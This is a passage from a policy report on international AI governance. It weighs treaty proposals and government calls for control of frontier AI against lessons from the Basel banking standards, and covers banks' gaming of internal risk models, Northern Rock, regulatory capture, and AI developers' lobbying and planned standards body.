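The practical obstacles are considerable. Customs officers can check a shipment of chips more easily than they can find out which model helped design a car. A ban would also hurt importing countries whose businesses relied on the excluded models. The European Union used market access to make American hedge fund managers follow its rules, but a manager could comply without any change in American law, whereas certification would require the home government to act. Certification would put the most pressure on mid-sized countries that depend on exports and the least on a country with a large domestic market and the leading developers.

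### A treaty for extreme risks only

A treaty could be easier to agree on if it covered less. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper published in July by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, divides AI governance into three layers:

- A binding agreement would deal only with the most extreme risks: people losing control of the most powerful AI systems, or using them for biological attacks, cyberattacks or military harm.
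- Voluntary technical cooperation would cover methods of evaluation, formats for incident reports, documentation of models and recognition of one another's assessments. The network of AI safety institutes would do part of this work, alongside the OECD and the UN's telecommunication agency.
- Each state would decide everything else for itself, including its rules on content, data and industrial policy.

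The binding layer would apply only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and had shown capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. That is 10 to 100 times the computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel on AI to review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

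This division matches Verdier's theory closely. The institutes would handle coordination, and states would save the slow work of a treaty for the problems that need enforcement. Stauffacher notes that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance, and argues that most countries will reject binding rules that seem to protect the countries that already have the technology. He would therefore trade across issues, offering them shared regional computing centres, open models financed as public goods and help in adapting open models in return for accepting the rules. His precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. He warns that many countries in the Global South think the promise went largely unfulfilled.

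The offer would attract countries without frontier developers, but the restrictions would fall on the few that have them. The United States and China do not need help with access to AI, so they would need another reason to join. Stauffacher argues that rivals could negotiate a threshold based on capability because it treats American, Chinese, European and open models alike. But a neutral rule can still disadvantage the leader more than a country that is catching up.

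Stauffacher's main precedent also supports only part of the plan. After 2008, regulators agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and left most other banking rules to national governments. This is good evidence for keeping the scope narrow, but it does not show that the rules for extreme AI risks have to be binding, because the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board wrote the bank requirements without a treaty.

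### The call led by Finland and Norway

Some governments have begun to ask for a stronger institution. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which President Alexander Stubb had launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

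Reports of the number of signatories differ. The launch text lists 22 people: 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain some of the confusion. The Finnish president's office also counted 20 countries in its Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission, and by mid-October *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) put the number at more than 30. The statement had remained open for endorsements, so the higher figures may also have been correct when published.

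According to Stanciuc's September report, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, which matters more than the exact number of signatories. The countries that did sign promised very little. They demanded mandatory testing from companies but did not commit to passing laws that would require it. The institution they want to explore could help countries detect a breach, but the text gives it no way to punish one.

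Komaitis supports the testing but doubts the need for a new global body. He would build expertise in many countries and connect the institutes, much as internet security developed after the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the network in 1988. Response teams multiplied, and in 1990 they formed a forum to exchange information, with no central authority over them. This worked partly because a weakness in one network threatened the others, so every team gained from sharing what it knew. A government that delays its own country's best model gives up more than those teams did. Komaitis's stronger point is that governments now risk depending on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. A treaty organisation would have the same problem if its members had no experts of their own.

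Two more texts followed in Paris on 10 November. Governments agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a separate call from President Emmanuel Macron and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked means of enforcement.

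### Testing the case for a treaty

Verdier's 2013 article argues that finance has networks largely because of its history. After the Second World War, governments wrote treaties for money and trade but not for private international finance, because they expected to keep capital from moving freely across borders. When the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the 1970s, regulators faced new cross-border problems and had no authority to create treaties, so they formed networks. Great powers have since tended to prefer informal arrangements, in which they can use their influence more easily. Defenders of networks sometimes treat their long use in finance as a sign that they suit the job, but on this account AI policymakers have no particular reason to copy finance.

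The same history also shows the limits of treaties. The IMF's Articles of Agreement legally required member states to maintain a fixed value for their currencies, but the system ended once important members no longer found it worth keeping. Zaring's reply to Verdier, that states breach treaties too, applies here. States can also leave treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

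Treaties can leave gaps as well. In 1988 governments agreed on a UN convention against drug trafficking, but members of the G7, the group of leading industrial democracies, thought it did too little to involve banks in preventing money laundering. In 1989, before the convention came into force, they pushed their own plan, which led to the Financial Action Task Force, an informal body with its own standards. Verdier himself notes that powerful countries have used the Task Force and the OECD to coerce offshore financial centres. An informal body can therefore enforce a standard if powerful governments apply the pressure, though it will be much harder to use against those governments themselves.

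The speed of AI development adds another difficulty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* expects any international body to struggle to keep its standards up to date. Negotiators could set only general duties in a treaty and let experts revise the thresholds, as Stauffacher proposes, but those experts would work much as a network does.

A treaty also binds states, so someone still has to inspect the companies. Trager and colleagues propose that national authorities do this. Under Stauffacher's proposal, states would need authorities that could find out how much computation a developer had used and what its model could do. A government with a weak regulator could sign either agreement and fail to carry it out.

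### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether the leading states would hold back if each were confident that the others would too. If so, regulators can make progress by sharing evidence and checking one another's work. But a government that would race anyway is likely to change course only if it faces a penalty or comes to see the danger differently.

The two camps also read the financial record differently. Verdier's theory predicts that members of a network will relax a standard when it hurts their own firms and nobody can punish them for doing so. To answer him, defenders of networks need cases in which regulators kept such a standard for years, even after memories of the crisis that prompted it had faded.

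Both camps need to know how quickly a country could discover that another had broken an AI rule. This depends on whether tests can measure the relevant dangers and whether regulators can see models before release. If they cannot, a treaty would be nearly as likely to fail as a network, since states cannot penalise a breach they do not know about.

The case for trade limits depends on how much the countries willing to impose them buy from the leading developers, and how long they could manage without those products. A treaty might bind states more firmly than a network would, but it might also arrive after the models it was meant to govern. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. His attempt should give some idea of whether the countries missing from the September call would accept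 binding rules, and how long agreement would take.

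## What the Basel standards did before and during the 2008 crisis

Anyone who recommends the Basel Committee as a model has to account for the 2008 financial crisis. Twenty years after the Committee's members agreed on a minimum for bank capital, governments had to rescue many of the world's largest banks. The Committee had just replaced its first standard with one that let large banks estimate their own risks. How far this counts against networks of regulators depends on how much of the damage the standards caused and whether another kind of institution would have written better ones.

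### From risk weight to capital requirement

The 1988 Accord, now known as Basel I, and both its successors use the same ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank multiplies each asset by a percentage, the risk weight, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital must be at least 8 percent of that total. A bank that lends 100 million to companies therefore needs 8 million in capital if the loans have a risk weight of 100 percent, and 4 million if the weight is 50 percent.

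Basel I used only a handful of risk weights: 0 percent for cash, 20 percent for claims on banks in developed countries, 50 percent for home mortgages and 100 percent for most loans to companies and consumers. Haldane and Madouros (2012) recalled in their speech *The dog and the frisbee* that the text ran to 30 pages and that a bank could work out its capital ratio with pad and pen. But a loan to a shaky company required no more capital than a loan to a sound one and paid more interest, so banks had a reason to choose the riskier assets within each category.

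The Committee published Basel II in 2004, partly to remove this incentive. Most banks would still use standard weights, some of them tied to the grades that rating agencies gave. Large banks could instead ask their supervisor for permission to use internal models, meaning their own estimates of risk. For a loan to a company, the main estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Suppose a bank puts this at 0.38 percent for 100 million of such loans. Basel II's formula then works roughly as follows:

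1. Estimate the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand. Here it is about 8.3 percent.
2. Assume that the bank loses 45 percent of each defaulted loan, which makes a loss of 3.75 million.
3. Subtract the 0.17 million that the bank should expect to lose in an average year, which leaves 3.58 million.
4. Add 37 percent, because loans with two and a half years left to run can lose value before anyone defaults. The bank needs about 4.9 million.

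If the bank lowers its estimate to 0.27 percent, the requirement falls to 4.1 million, although the loans are the same.

The table shows the capital, in millions, that a bank needed for 100 million of each of three kinds of asset. The last column leaves out a 6 percent add-on that applied to banks using models.

| Asset | Basel I | Basel II, standard weights | Basel II, banks using models |
|---|---|---|---|
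| Loans to companies without a credit rating | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.9 in the example above |
| Home mortgages | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 at Northern Rock's weight of 15 percent |
| Top-rated securitised debt | 8.0, or 4.0 in some countries if home loans backed it | 1.6 | As little as 0.56 |

Securitised debt consists of bonds that pay out from a pool of loans. Holders of the top-rated bonds are paid first, so they lose money only after holders of the lower-rated bonds have. Even banks that used their own risk models took the risk weight for these bonds from the credit rating agency's rating.

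The gap between the rows gave banks a reason to relabel their loans. A bank with 100 million of company loans could pool them, sell the riskiest 10 million to investors and keep the rest as top-rated bonds. Under Basel II's standard weights, its capital requirement fell from 8 million to 1.44 million. Its risk fell too, because the investors would bear the first 10 million of losses. But in a slump severe enough to cause larger losses, the bank had less than a fifth of the capital it would have been required to hold against the original loans.

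### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north-east of England, planned to pay out some of the capital that Basel II would no longer require it to hold. It had been a building society, owned by its savers and borrowers, until it became a bank in 1997. Over the next nine years its assets grew from £15.8 billion to £101 billion, while the share of its funding from savers and other retail customers fell from 63 percent to 22 percent. Most of the rest came from selling bonds backed by its mortgages and from borrowing in the money markets.

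On 29 June 2007 Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) approved Northern Rock's use of its own models. Adam Applegarth, the bank's chief executive, later told MPs that the risk weight on its home mortgages had fallen from 50 percent to 15 percent. The bank held £86.8 billion of these mortgages, so the change would have cut the capital it needed for them from about £3.5 billion to about £1 billion, although Basel II's transitional limits delayed part of the reduction. On 25 July the bank announced that it would raise its interim dividend by 30.3 percent because it expected to have surplus capital for the next three or four years.

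The markets that funded Northern Rock froze on 9 August. The bank could not sell its next batch of mortgage bonds and had to ask the Bank of England for help. The BBC broke the news on the evening of 13 September, and by the next day savers were queuing outside branches in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The run stopped only when the government guaranteed the savers' deposits.

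Northern Rock ran out of cash because it had financed long-term mortgages with short-term loans that it constantly had to renew. The dividend did not cause the run. Property Week reported that the £60 million payment was due on 26 October, so the bank still had the money when the queues formed. The British liquidity rule required banks to hold enough liquid assets for only the first week of a crisis. The FSA had told the bank in July that it was unhappy with the scenarios the bank used to test its resilience, but it had already approved the models.

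In January 2008 the *Fifth Report* of Parliament's Treasury Committee called the directors "the principal authors" of the bank's difficulties and said the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. That order of blame seems fair. Basel II played a smaller but still damaging part by giving a fragile bank official grounds for reducing its capital just before it needed lenders' confidence.

### How banks used their own models

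Northern Rock's low risk weight may have been accurate, since a smaller share of its borrowers was in arrears than at the average British lender. Researchers needed to compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower to find out whether banks generally used models to understate risk.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks' estimates of the probability that the same company would default within a year. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted internal models, and they moved their loans to the new system in stages as supervisors approved each model. One bank's estimate for a company could therefore already determine the capital requirement for its loan, while another bank's estimate for the same company had no such effect yet. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not.

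These estimates were also lower than the default rates that followed. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. The banks charged higher interest on these loans than on loans still under the old rules, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The understatement was greatest where a bank was short of capital or where a lower estimate reduced its required capital most.

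Behn and colleagues think the banks exploited the discretion that the rules gave them, but do not allege fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not drop when the loans moved to the new system, and the worst errors were in loans made after the reform. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors could easily miss a bias. The banks that adopted models also expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others, so the largest banks gained the most from the reform.

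Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries between 2004 and 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank's models, the ratio of its risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, this raised the capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital. The fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks, and where supervisors had weak legal powers or oversaw many banks that used models. Weakly capitalised banks also increased their dividends more after approval, as Northern Rock had planned to do.

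This evidence is less conclusive than the German study, because a bank might have moved into safer assets around the time of approval. Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loans banks held, but this only partly rules out that explanation. Their comparison of failed banks is stronger evidence, because banks without models reported rising risk before they failed and banks with models did not. According to Behn and colleagues, three later studies, by Plosser and Santos, Begley and colleagues, and Berg and Koziol, confirmed the German findings in other settings.

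The Basel Committee eventually examined differences in how banks measured risk in *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013). Supervisors supplied data on more than 100 large banks, and 32 of these banks assessed a common set of borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was. At the extremes, a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent could have reported anything from 8 to 12 percent because of its modelling practices alone.

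Most of the variation in weights, however, came from real differences in what the banks held. Europe Economics' *Uses and abuses of modelling adjustments*, which a banking lobby commissioned, cites a Basel Committee estimate of 75 percent. The estimate is reasonable evidence against the charge that the weights meant nothing, but it does not rebut the German study. Banks that agree with one another can all be too optimistic, and only a comparison with actual defaults would reveal it.

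AI regulators would create a similar incentive if they let a developer's own test results determine how strictly they treated its model. German supervisors examined each bank's models before approving them, had years of data on defaults, and still accepted estimates that were too low.

### The case for a cruder measure

One response is to drop the risk weights. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total assets, so a bank cannot improve it by reporting less risk. Haldane and Madouros compared risk-weighted ratios and leverage ratios at about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. Later, 37 of these banks failed or needed government intervention. Their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different from the other banks', but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

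They found the reverse among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. For these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. One possible reason is that small banks' risks are simpler to measure. Another is that these banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. That may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, which the risk-weighted ratio would have reflected.

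Later research mostly supports the split between large and small banks. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio worked better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Aikman et al. found that simple indicators often predicted which large banks would fail better than complex ones did.

In an earlier study of 589 banks, *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights. Evidence from 2007-10*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) found that banks' risk weights from 2005 helped to predict failure but those from 2006 did not. The leverage ratio helped to predict failure only when they used the 2006 figures. They suggest that banks began to manipulate the weights once they expected trouble.

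Regulators should use both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio, since a bank that games one will often be constrained by the other. These results do not justify relying on the leverage ratio alone, because a measure can predict failure well while few banks have to meet it and become less informative once they all do. A bank that needs the same capital for a government bond as for a risky loan also has a strong incentive to make the loan.

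### How much of the crisis the rules explain

Banks have a good argument that Basel II's models came too late to cause the crisis. The IEA's *Basel RWA and rules of thumb in risk management* reports this argument from the Institute of International Finance, a bank lobby, which says most banks began using the models only in 2008. The United States, Japan and South Korea did not allow them until after that year. When American banks made and packaged the mortgages at the centre of the crisis, most of these banks were still under Basel I.

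The timing does not rule out Basel I as a contributor to the crisis. It required half as much capital for a home mortgage as for a company loan, whatever the borrower's income, and none for a promise to lend for up to a year. A bank could therefore set up a separate company to hold securitised debt, promise to lend it money if investors stopped doing so, and renew the promise every 364 days, without holding capital against that promise. When investors stopped lending in 2007, the debt came back to the banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite research by Acharya and colleagues which found that banks had structured such guarantees to reduce their capital requirements.

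National regulators loosened the rules further. In 2001 American regulators cut the risk weight on top-rated securitised debt to 20 percent, years before Basel II took effect. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks, including Lehman Brothers, calculate their capital using a version of Basel II's method.

A second defence is that much of the trouble arose where the Basel standards did not apply. Mortgage brokers made many of the worst loans, the insurer AIG sold protection that it could not pay out on, and many banks ran out of cash before they ran out of capital. The Basel Committee's *International convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1988) dealt almost entirely with credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. This shows that better weights would not have prevented the crisis. But a standard's omissions can do harm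 if supervisors and investors treat a bank that meets it as safe.

The models probably did more harm in Europe, where banks adopted them earlier. In their 2012 study, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that the weighted ratio lost its predictive power mainly at banks under Basel II. At banks not yet under it, the two ratios predicted about equally well. The models therefore look more like a reason some banks entered the crisis with too little capital, and supervisors did not notice, than a cause of the crisis itself.

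### Faults of the standard and faults of the network

The low weights on mortgages and top-rated debt were faults in the standard's content, and a treaty would probably have contained them too, because many officials and investors believed these assets were safe. American regulators reached the same view on securitised debt when they acted alone, and the liquidity rule that failed at Northern Rock was British. A treaty might also have made the mistakes harder to correct.

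Other faults had more to do with how the network operated. In 1999 the Committee set out to replace Basel I. It published the new text in 2004, and its members began to apply it only around 2007. By then, banks had spent years exploiting the weaknesses of the old standard. Bargaining also produced some of the lower requirements, such as the low risk weight that Germany won for its mortgage bonds in 1988. Banks lobbied hard to use their own models.

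The most serious fault of this kind was that each country's supervisors approved their own banks' models, and nobody outside checked the results. The Committee published its first comparison of banks' weights for credit risk in July 2013, about six years after the first approvals. A supervisor that accepted low estimates gave its banks an advantage over foreign competitors, behaviour that Verdier's theory predicts. The finding that weights fell further where supervision was weak is consistent with this, though it could also reflect a shortage of staff or skill.

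An international inspectorate might have noticed the differences between countries sooner. But it would have struggled to find the bias that Behn and colleagues measured, because German supervisors had full legal powers over the banks and did not correct it. Regulators can address part of this problem without a treaty by giving all firms the same test and publishing the spread of results. A network of AI regulators could do this from the start, although comparing developers would not reveal an error they all shared.

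### Basel III and the shocks of 2020 and 2023

The Committee agreed on Basel III in 2010, two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. That was fast for a network that had taken five years over Basel II, but it took a crisis to produce the urgency. The new standard, with later additions, changed the rules in four main ways:

- **Capital:** Banks need common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, equal to 4.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Under Basel II, 2 percent was enough. They also need a buffer of another 2.5 percent, and a bank that dips into it must limit its dividends and bonuses.
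- **Leverage:** Capital must equal at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk weights.
- **Liquidity:** Banks must hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A second rule requires stable funding over a year.
- **Surcharge:** Banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system need between 1 and 3.5 percent more common equity. The rate depends on such things as a bank's size, its links to other banks and how easily others could replace its services. The Financial Stability Board publishes the list of these banks, usually about 30 of them, each year.

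A bank subject to the lowest capital surcharge now needs 8 million in common equity for 100 million of company loans at full risk weight, compared with 2 million under Basel II. For 100 million of mortgages at Northern Rock's risk weight of 15 percent, the risk-based rules would require less than 1.6 million in capital even with the buffer, but the leverage ratio requires 3 million. The liquidity rules address the weakness that caused Northern Rock to fail.

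The leverage ratio also tends to restrain banks more than the risk-weighted ratio does during booms, when banks are taking on the risks that cause later losses. In *Are bank capital ratios pro-cyclical?*, Brei and Gambacorta studied banks from 14 advanced economies between 1995 and 2012 and found the leverage ratio significantly more countercyclical than the risk-weighted ratio.

Bank supervisors could calculate the surcharge, which Stauffacher takes as a precedent for AI, from figures that banks already reported. They also continued to let banks use internal models, despite the evidence against those models. In 2017 the Committee set a limit on the models, which may not reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would produce. Members have adopted this limit unevenly.

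The Covid-19 pandemic was the first severe global test of Basel III. Banks entered 2020 with far more capital than they had held in 2007, and no wave of failures followed. But governments paid workers' wages and guaranteed loans, and central banks bought enormous quantities of bonds. Supervisors in several countries also restricted dividends, which kept capital in the banks. Basel III very likely helped, but we can't tell how the banks would have done without the public support.

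The bank failures of March 2023 are more informative. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender with about $200 billion in assets, had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Its depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. US regulators had exempted banks of its kind from the 30-day liquidity rule and let it ignore unrealised losses on bonds it classed as available for sale when calculating its capital. The United States had chosen to apply less than Basel III, but it could argue that it had kept to the Basel standards because they are meant for internationally active banks.

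Credit Suisse is a harder case for defenders of the standard. It was on the list of banks subject to the capital surcharge, and at the end of 2022 it reported capital and liquidity ratios well above the minimum. Its clients still withdrew their money after years of scandals and losses, because they doubted its management and prospects, which the ratios do not measure. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to its rival UBS. No member had to break or weaken the rules for this to happen.

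## Whether the regulated firms write the rules

Large banks asked to use their own risk models, and Basel II allowed it. Critics often cite this as a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. But a regulator may also agree with a firm because the firm is right, or because both are making the same mistake.

Firms can influence a regulator in several ways. They lobby for or against rules in meetings, letters and the press. They know more about their own business than the regulator does, so it may have to rely on their data and explanations. Staff move between firms and the regulator, taking friendships and habits with them. Regulators may also come to share the industry's outlook without any pressure. These problems need different remedies, since a ban on taking industry jobs doesn't help a regulator that can get data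 only from the firms.

### Early access to the Basel Committee

In *From failure to failure*, the political scientist Ranjit Lall (2012) argues that large banks shaped Basel II and Basel III because they were the first to take part in the rule-making. Once a committee has built a draft around an idea, the idea is hard to drop, so people who join later can change only details. The first to join usually know someone on the committee. Lall traced both agreements through official documents, press releases and interviews, and compared the Basel Committee's first proposals with the banks' requests and the final rules.

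| Subject | First proposal | Banks' request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of loans (Basel II) | Ratings from outside agencies | Large banks' own estimates | Own estimates allowed |
| Losses from market prices (1990s, kept in Basel II) | One standard method | Banks' own models | Own models allowed |
| Credit derivatives (Basel II) | An extra capital charge | No charge | No charge |
| Top-rated securitised debt (Basel II) | Risk weight of 20 percent | A lower weight | 7 percent for banks using models |
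| Leverage ratio (Basel III) | An international minimum | A non-binding ratio | 3 percent, non-binding until at least 2018 |

The main lobby was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association of large banks. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee when it agreed the 1988 Accord, co-founded the IIF. In 1995 a later chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, met the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, at a social occasion, and they agreed to set up confidential talks between banks and supervisors. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the work on Basel II, was a friend of Dallara's. The IIF had a group ready to advise on Basel II before negotiations began.

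Lall's best-documented case is the decision on internal models. The IIF began pressing for them in November 1997. The following year, economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve published doubts about the quality of banks' internal ratings, and the Committee's first paper on Basel II contained only a few paragraphs on the idea. By mid-2000 every Committee member supported it, and a working group was developing the details with the IIF. America's small community banks noticed only when the second draft came out in 2001. An official of one of their associations said the approach was by then "already set in stone". Five developing countries objected at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, and McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

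The Committee had promised at the outset to keep at least the existing amount of capital in the banking system and to make competition fairer. In a 2006 study, it found that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7 percent for banks using the most advanced models and rise by 1.7 percent for banks using the standard weights.

This evidence of who met whom, and when, is persuasive, but it is harder to show that the meetings caused the decisions. A former Committee member told Lall that the industry had convinced regulators that credit derivatives were safer than they were, and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks". The remark suggests that banks put pressure on regulators, but also that regulators believed what the industry told them. Lall also judged Basel III early, when the leverage ratio, the one-year stable funding rule and the surcharge on the largest banks all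 looked likely to stay non-binding. The Committee later made all three binding parts of its standards.

### Lobbying that failed

Kevin Young used archives and interviews to study lobbying of the same Committee in *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012), and reached a more cautious conclusion. Banks had plenty of access but did not always get what they wanted, and some of their influence made rules stricter. His earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), covers lobbying campaigns over Basel II internationally and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. It uses case histories, statistics and an analysis of which combinations of conditions went with successful lobbying. No single condition was enough for success, the successful combination was fragile, and conflict between businesses strongly affected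 the result.

Lall concentrated on rules that fell short of what their makers wanted, an approach that can easily miss failed lobbying. Goldbach, another political scientist, counted both successes and failures in the Basel II negotiations. International banks had 17 positions adopted and 26 rejected, the Committee itself had 28 adopted and 17 rejected, and American regulators had 18 of each. But this count gives every position equal weight, and permission to use internal models was probably worth more to large banks than many of the points they lost.

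Basel III shows a similar mixture. In *When Does Finance Win?*, Commain (2022) followed 29 issues from proposal to final rule. Banks won important concessions, but regulators also introduced demanding measures that the industry had strongly opposed. Financial lobbies succeeded when they acted together and when circumstances outside their control also favoured them.

Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who later joined the Federal Reserve's board, gave domestic politics a larger role in *Banking on Basel* (2008). In Lall's description of this approach, regulators bargain abroad for a deal that interest groups at home will accept. Tarullo also questioned whether countries gained much from harmonising their capital rules so extensively. Lall replies that Basel II benefited large banks rather than a broad coalition, and that legislators could not properly scrutinise such technical rules. But the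 United States eventually applied only parts of Basel II, and only to some banks. Goldbach notes that groups in a political system like the American one can join late and still succeed if they raise enough alarm at home, so the community banks that lost in Lall's account of Basel had another chance in Washington.

### Regulators and their national champions

A better test would compare regulators' positions with those of their banks on every issue, including the ones where the banks lost. The Committee keeps these positions secret, but the trade publication Risk.net reported many of them, apparently from leaks. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) uses these reports and other records to compare the positions of regulators from the main negotiating countries with those of each country's largest banks, its "national champions", on 30 issues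 from Basel II and III.

The champions opposed a proposal in 119 cases, and their regulators joined them in only 36. No regulator opposed a proposal that its champion accepted. The pattern is much sharper when the cases are divided by whom the rule would hurt:

| Champion's objection | Regulator also objected | Regulator did not object |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would hurt it more than foreign rivals | 28 | 8 |
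| Rule would affect rivals in a similar way | 8 | 75 |

The Committee delayed, weakened or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals. The reported figures imply that these included all eight that divided the champions and only three of the other 22. These results point to rivalry between countries, since regulators mostly resisted rules that put their own country's banks at a disadvantage, and the consensus rule let them do it. Lall, by contrast, sees an international group of large banks winning at everyone else's expense.

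Haselmann and colleagues also asked whether regulators were protecting their national economies or favouring large banks. Regulators followed their champions just as closely in countries where small banks held more of the market. In a separate analysis of about 1,500 speeches, officials' tone towards regulation changed with their champions' positions. When champions disagreed with one another, the link was stronger for officials who had worked at a large bank for more than five years. One German official, Andreas Dombret, said in October 2015 that a floor under the results of banks' models was reasonable, but opposed it in November 2016.

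These findings suggest capture through careers and outlook but do not prove it. The failure of one very large bank can endanger a country even if small banks do most of its lending. The study also counted a regulator as not objecting when it found no record of a position, so it may have missed some objections. Researchers still disagree about what counts as dilution. Haselmann and colleagues say the liquidity rules passed almost unchanged, whereas Lall says the Committee assumed milder withdrawals and let banks count more kinds of bonds as liquid. They may have compared the final rules with different drafts.

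On balance, large banks had considerable influence over Basel II's models but did not control the Committee. Igan and Lambert (2019) reviewed the wider evidence for the IMF in *Bank Lobbying* and found it consistent with capture, though that does not prove capture occurred. Minutes from the working groups would be the most useful further evidence, because they could show whether members changed their minds before or after hearing from the IIF.

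### The same channels in AI

Early research on AI lobbying relied on the views of people close to policy. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems governments consider. Such interviews can identify a method of influence but cannot measure how often it changes a rule.

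By 2026 developers were setting the agenda in public. Over five weeks that summer, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing before release and a single American-led body to set standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and asked for a federal agency that could block a release. The developers were asking for some regulation, but they were also the first to describe it in detail, which is how Lall thinks large banks gained their advantage.

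Regulators' dependence on firms for information looks worse in AI than in banking. Bank supervisors can demand a bank's records by law. Outside testers of AI models get access at the company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. These testers have a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if it never threatens to withdraw access. A developer that also supplies the computing power can limit how many tests anyone runs. The testers may then have to accept the company's own results, much as American aviation officials left some checks to Boeing's staff.

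Skilled people are scarce too, and private companies employ more and more of them. A government institute that cannot match their pay may have to recruit from the developers or lose staff to them. Recruiting from developers brings knowledge into government, so it is not always harmful. But Haselmann and colleagues' results suggest that industry experience can also affect which side an official takes.

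Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to detect, because developers and regulators may agree on a danger for good reasons. All three company plans emphasised national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. A captured AI regulator could test strictly for some harms and not at all for others.

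### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three developers have since moved from proposing a standards body to planning their own. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. Days later, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind.

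A draft executive order then stalled. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

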